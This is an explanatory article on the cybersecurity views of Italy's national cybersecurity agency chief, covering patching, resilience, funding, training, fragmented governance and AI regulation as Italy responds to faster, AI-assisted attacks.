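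A hospital that installs every patch immediately may break the software that sends X-rays to the wards. If it waits a month to test them all, it leaves itself open to attack, as the Joomla sites did. It can instead test each patch on a few machines first and prioritize the urgent ones. In July 2026 the CVE catalogue gained 9,919 new flaws, and ACN knew of attackers exploiting 13 of them. Attackers may exploit more later, but picking out the dangerous flaws is much like sorting the hospital's alarms, and AI can help with it.

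## Why does she say Italy must move faster, and what does she propose?

Ciardi worries that technology is changing faster than Italy is preparing for it, and hospitals that can't keep up with security patches are a small example. She made most of this argument on 9 July 2026 at a conference that the Med-Or Italian Foundation and the Luiss School of Government held in Rome. Her appeals for more money followed in November.

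### From faster technology to an "existential" threat

Technology is advancing ever faster, according to the opening lines of a 13 November Milano Finanza article on Ciardi's views, which Zazoom reproduces. The rest of her argument comes from her July speech, in which she said Italian society is now "structurally digital", so if its digital systems fail, much else fails with them. Protecting those systems is therefore a condition for everything else the country wants to do. OlbiaNotizie quotes her as calling cybersecurity an "enabling factor" for the existence of modern societies, and no longer a separate branch of security.

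When Ciardi called the threat existential, she was talking about health care, electricity, gas and water, not human extinction, which is what people who write about AI risk often mean by the word. She is right that these services depend on one another. A long power cut also stops the pumps that supply a town's water, and a hospital's generator needs fuel deliveries to keep running. But nothing in her own review of the first half of 2026 came near a collapse of these services. Her director, Andrea Quacivi, sounded calmer in November. According to il Giornale, he told Italians to update their phones but did not advise them to stockpile food, cash or medicine.

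Her answer to the threat is resilience, which matters more as attacks get faster. The hours a service loses in a year roughly equal the number of successful attacks multiplied by the time it takes to recover from each. Suppose a water company suffers two successful attacks a year and needs 30 hours to recover from each, so it loses 60 hours. If AI doubles the number of successful attacks, the loss rises to 120 hours. The company can't control how many people attack it, but if it keeps good backups and rehearses its recovery, it might recover from each attack in 15 hours, which would bring the loss back to 60. Faster recovery doesn't undo data theft, because restoring a patient's records from a backup doesn't make them secret again.

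Officials also use "resilient" much more loosely. On 11 November the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, called Italy resilient when asked about election interference, according to Zazoom's *Piantedosi* (2026). Five days later la Repubblica published Ciardi's warning that votes were at risk of manipulation. Both could be right, but the public would learn more from recovery times than from either statement.

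The case for moving faster is strongest where the remedy takes years. In a note of 5 December on encryption, quoted in Radiocor's *Cybersicurezza*, ACN says that AI's rapid progress in mathematics and codebreaking has raised doubts about how long today's encryption will last. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, but the agency concludes that this uncertainty is no reason to wait, because encryption is used almost everywhere and replacing it is slow. A hospital, for example, might need six years to replace its encryption and want patient records to stay private for twenty years after that. An intruder can copy the encrypted files now and keep them until someone breaks the code, so the old encryption has to hold for 26 years, or 29 if the hospital starts three years late. The note doesn't quote Ciardi, but it supports her point about speed better than any of her own known statements.

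In 2024 Ciardi said that attackers and defenders would each respond to the other's advances. This is the closest she is known to have come, in a dated remark, to calling any of this an AI arms race.

Her urgency is slightly at odds with her interview that same July, in which she told Il Sole 24 Ore that the figures showed Italy "heading in the right direction". Italy could be improving and still be too slow, but to show that it is too slow she would need a measure of the gap between attackers and defenders, which the agency's figures don't provide.

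### More money, but for what?

Ciardi asked for more investment twice in four days, first in Milano Finanza and then in la Repubblica on 16 November. The timing helped because, according to Zazoom, the news earlier that month had been full of false alarms on flights, sabotage of refrigerated supply chains, and sensitive data on politicians and investigators turning up on the dark web. Besides the security argument, she made an economic one, that a country with weak defences is less competitive and less attractive to investors.

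A witness at parliamentary hearings had already asked for adequate funding over several years because the field develops so quickly, according to a summary by the Camera dei deputati (2025), the lower house of Parliament. Funding over several years matters because a council can buy a monitoring system with a single grant, but it also has to pay someone to read the alarms every year after that.

Italy does have long-term funding for this. ACN (2024) describes a national strategy for 2022 to 2026 with 82 measures, each with a responsible body and progress indicators, and cites the 2023 budget law as a source of funding. As passed, that law provided €70 million for the strategy in 2023, rising to €150 million a year from 2026. A second fund, for running costs, started at €10 million and reached €70 million a year from 2025. Together they come to €220 million a year from 2026, or less than €4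 per resident. Italy's full spending is much higher, because this total excludes ACN's own budget and whatever ministries, hospitals and companies spend on their own defences.

The EU's post-pandemic recovery fund added €623 million for cybersecurity, which the agency's report to Parliament on 2024 covers separately (ACN, 2025). But this funding was temporary, and countries had until the end of August 2026 to meet the fund's targets. The national strategy also expires this year. So Ciardi has a good case that the government must decide now what to pay for next, even without a new wave of attacks.

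The summaries of her November interviews give no figure for how much more Italy should spend, and "more investment" could mean anything from offline backups for small hospitals to an Italian AI model. The backups would do more for resilience in the next year or two.

### A cultural change and more specialists

Alongside the money, Ciardi wants what Milano Finanza's headline calls a "cultural leap". Her July interview gives one idea of what that might involve. She called it an important cultural step that some companies had sought ACN's help by reporting incidents they weren't legally required to report. A company that hides an attack protects its reputation, but its competitors may then fall for the same trick the following week. She also said that everyone shares responsibility for security, though institutions and professionals carry most of it.

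People may be less willing to do their part if they doubt that the state does its own part well. In a survey by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan, only 4.3% of Italians had full confidence that the government could protect itself from such attacks, though many of the rest may be fairly confident. The researchers argue that resilience is incomplete without the public's support, a view close to Ciardi's.

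She has talked about training for longer than about money. At the undated event on AI in Rome, she told Adnkronos that training would be fundamental for security and competitiveness, and for giving companies workers with the skills they now need. In July she said that ACN was in constant contact with schools and universities to spread a "digital culture".

An appeal for more recruits, both technical people and humanities graduates, circulated that summer. L'Opinionista and Scomunicando's *SICUREZZA INFORMATICA* (2026) published it under the same headline on 31 July, and the Scomunicando version included a promise of advice on getting hired. Four days later, *Carenza di esperti in cybersicurezza* (2026) presented much the same appeal as a job opportunity on a website in Puglia. The similarity suggests a press release, though it isn't clear who sent it. The shortage may well be real, but the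 appeal is weaker evidence of it than it looks, because people running a recruitment campaign would claim a shortage either way.

Training is also the slowest of her proposals. A student who starts a three-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2029, and by then AI may be doing much of the work the degree prepared them for. Retraining technicians who already work for hospitals and councils would bring results sooner.

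Roberto Baldoni, ACN's first director, told Rossi (2026), in *L'IA sta cambiando il paradigma della sicurezza*, that governments need technical expertise of their own and shouldn't rely on outside consultants or the leading AI laboratories. Baldoni, who now advises Italy's ambassador in Washington on technology, agrees with Ciardi about the pace. He said he had never seen technology change so quickly in his career as a computer scientist, and that countries that improvise will fall behind.

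His advice fills a gap in her programme. Suppose a company offers a ministry an AI system that it says will stop 99% of attacks. A ministry with no experts will have to take the company's word, or pay a consultant who may also work for the company. A ministry with a few good engineers can test the system on its own past incidents before buying it. Without such people, extra money could easily go to whichever company has the best sales team. But the state has to compete for these engineers with companies that can usually pay more.

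### Too many people in charge?

More money also won't settle who is responsible for what. When a national committee met on 10 November to discuss the attacks, Zazoom carried a headline with a complaint about "fragmented" responsibilities. Mastrantonio had argued similarly in June that fragmented governance and heavy dependence on foreign technology make Italy more fragile, and that the digital divide between regions makes the problem worse. There is no known public reply from ACN.

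The criticism is a little surprising, because Italy created ACN in 2021 largely to solve this problem. Part of the remaining division is deliberate. For example, a company may be more willing to ask for help from an agency that doesn't prosecute anyone. But it still causes problems. When criminals lock a hospital's files, the doctors want the computers back at once, while the police want to preserve them as evidence. The hospital also has to notify CSIRT Italia and, if patient data is at risk, the privacy authority. If nobody has agreed on the order of these steps beforehand, the hospital will have to work it out during the emergency.

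Vittorio Colao, the minister who helped to create ACN, describes a different kind of fragmentation. In the November interview that Pace reports, he said the public sector needs coordinated protection and a common design for its computer systems, and doesn't have one. If a thousand councils run the same system, one team can repair a flaw for all of them, instead of each council having to repair its own. A single flaw could also expose every council at once, but a common system would probably be worth that risk for small councils with no specialist. Colao is less critical of private companies, especially big financial ones, but he thinks small and medium-sized firms are still behind.

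Giovanni Ziccardi, a professor who studies law and computing, shares Ciardi's general alarm. Famiglia Cristiana's *Cyberattacchi e intelligenza artificiale*, an interview with him from the same week, presents threats ranging from hybrid warfare to AI as a danger to all of society. The interview supports her view of the problem more than any particular solution.

### Allies, ambition and hitting back

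Ciardi's colleagues talk about cooperation between countries more than she does. ACN's Massimo Marotti told Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor in September that ransomware had grown in recent years, but so had joint work to resist ransom demands. For example, if Dutch police seize a gang's server and find the keys that unlock its victims' files, a firm in Turin can recover its data without paying.

Ciardi said in July that Italy and Europe "absolutely must be in the game" on AI, and that a secure country that invests in technology can compete in the world with authority. The defence undersecretary, Matteo Perego di Cremnago, made a similar point in June, calling technological autonomy a strategic priority, according to Radiocor's *Cybersecurity*.

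However, ambition in AI and security against AI are separate goals. A hospital that depends on a foreign model to watch its network is in trouble if the supplier raises the price or the supplier's government cuts off access. A European model would remove that risk, but if it were worse at spotting intruders, the hospital would be less safe every day to guard against a rare event. The hospital could instead use the best model available and keep a second one ready, which would cost far less than building a national champion.

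In September 2025 the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, told Di Caro (2025), in the interview *Gli attacchi informatici sono guerra. È il momento di reagire*, that the time had perhaps come to move from defence to counter-attack. That requires knowing who attacked, and according to the Camera dei deputati's summary of parliamentary hearings, nobody can attribute an attack to a particular state with certainty. The summary also records a proposal for rules on authorising counter-attacks. Backups and rehearsals work whoever the attacker is, which is a strong practical argument for Ciardi's priorities, although a state could also counter-attack.

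### Rules that are strict and light at once

"I don't believe in deregulation," Ciardi said in July, arguing that AI is too powerful and pervasive to go without rules. She asked for "agile and intelligent" regulation that contains the extreme risks of certain technologies without holding back development.

Few people want clumsy regulation, so the hard cases are those where her two aims conflict. Suppose an AI model can find exploitable flaws in ordinary software within hours. A regulator could make its developer test it for months and restrict who may use it. Criminals would get it later, but so would the hospitals and software companies that could have used it to repair their own systems. Ciardi's formula doesn't specify how long a delay is acceptable or who should decide that a risk is extreme. Italy may not get to make these decisions for a model from California.

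The rules for organisations that need protection are easier to make agile. A regulator can tell a water company to install a particular kind of software, which may be out of date in two years. Or it can tell the company to restore its service within a day of an attack and to prove in a yearly drill that it can. The second rule still applies when technology changes, and it aims directly at resilience. It is also harder to enforce, because an inspector has to understand the drill rather than just check for a certificate. Colao complained in November that Italy specialises in certifications of every kind and neglects the substance.
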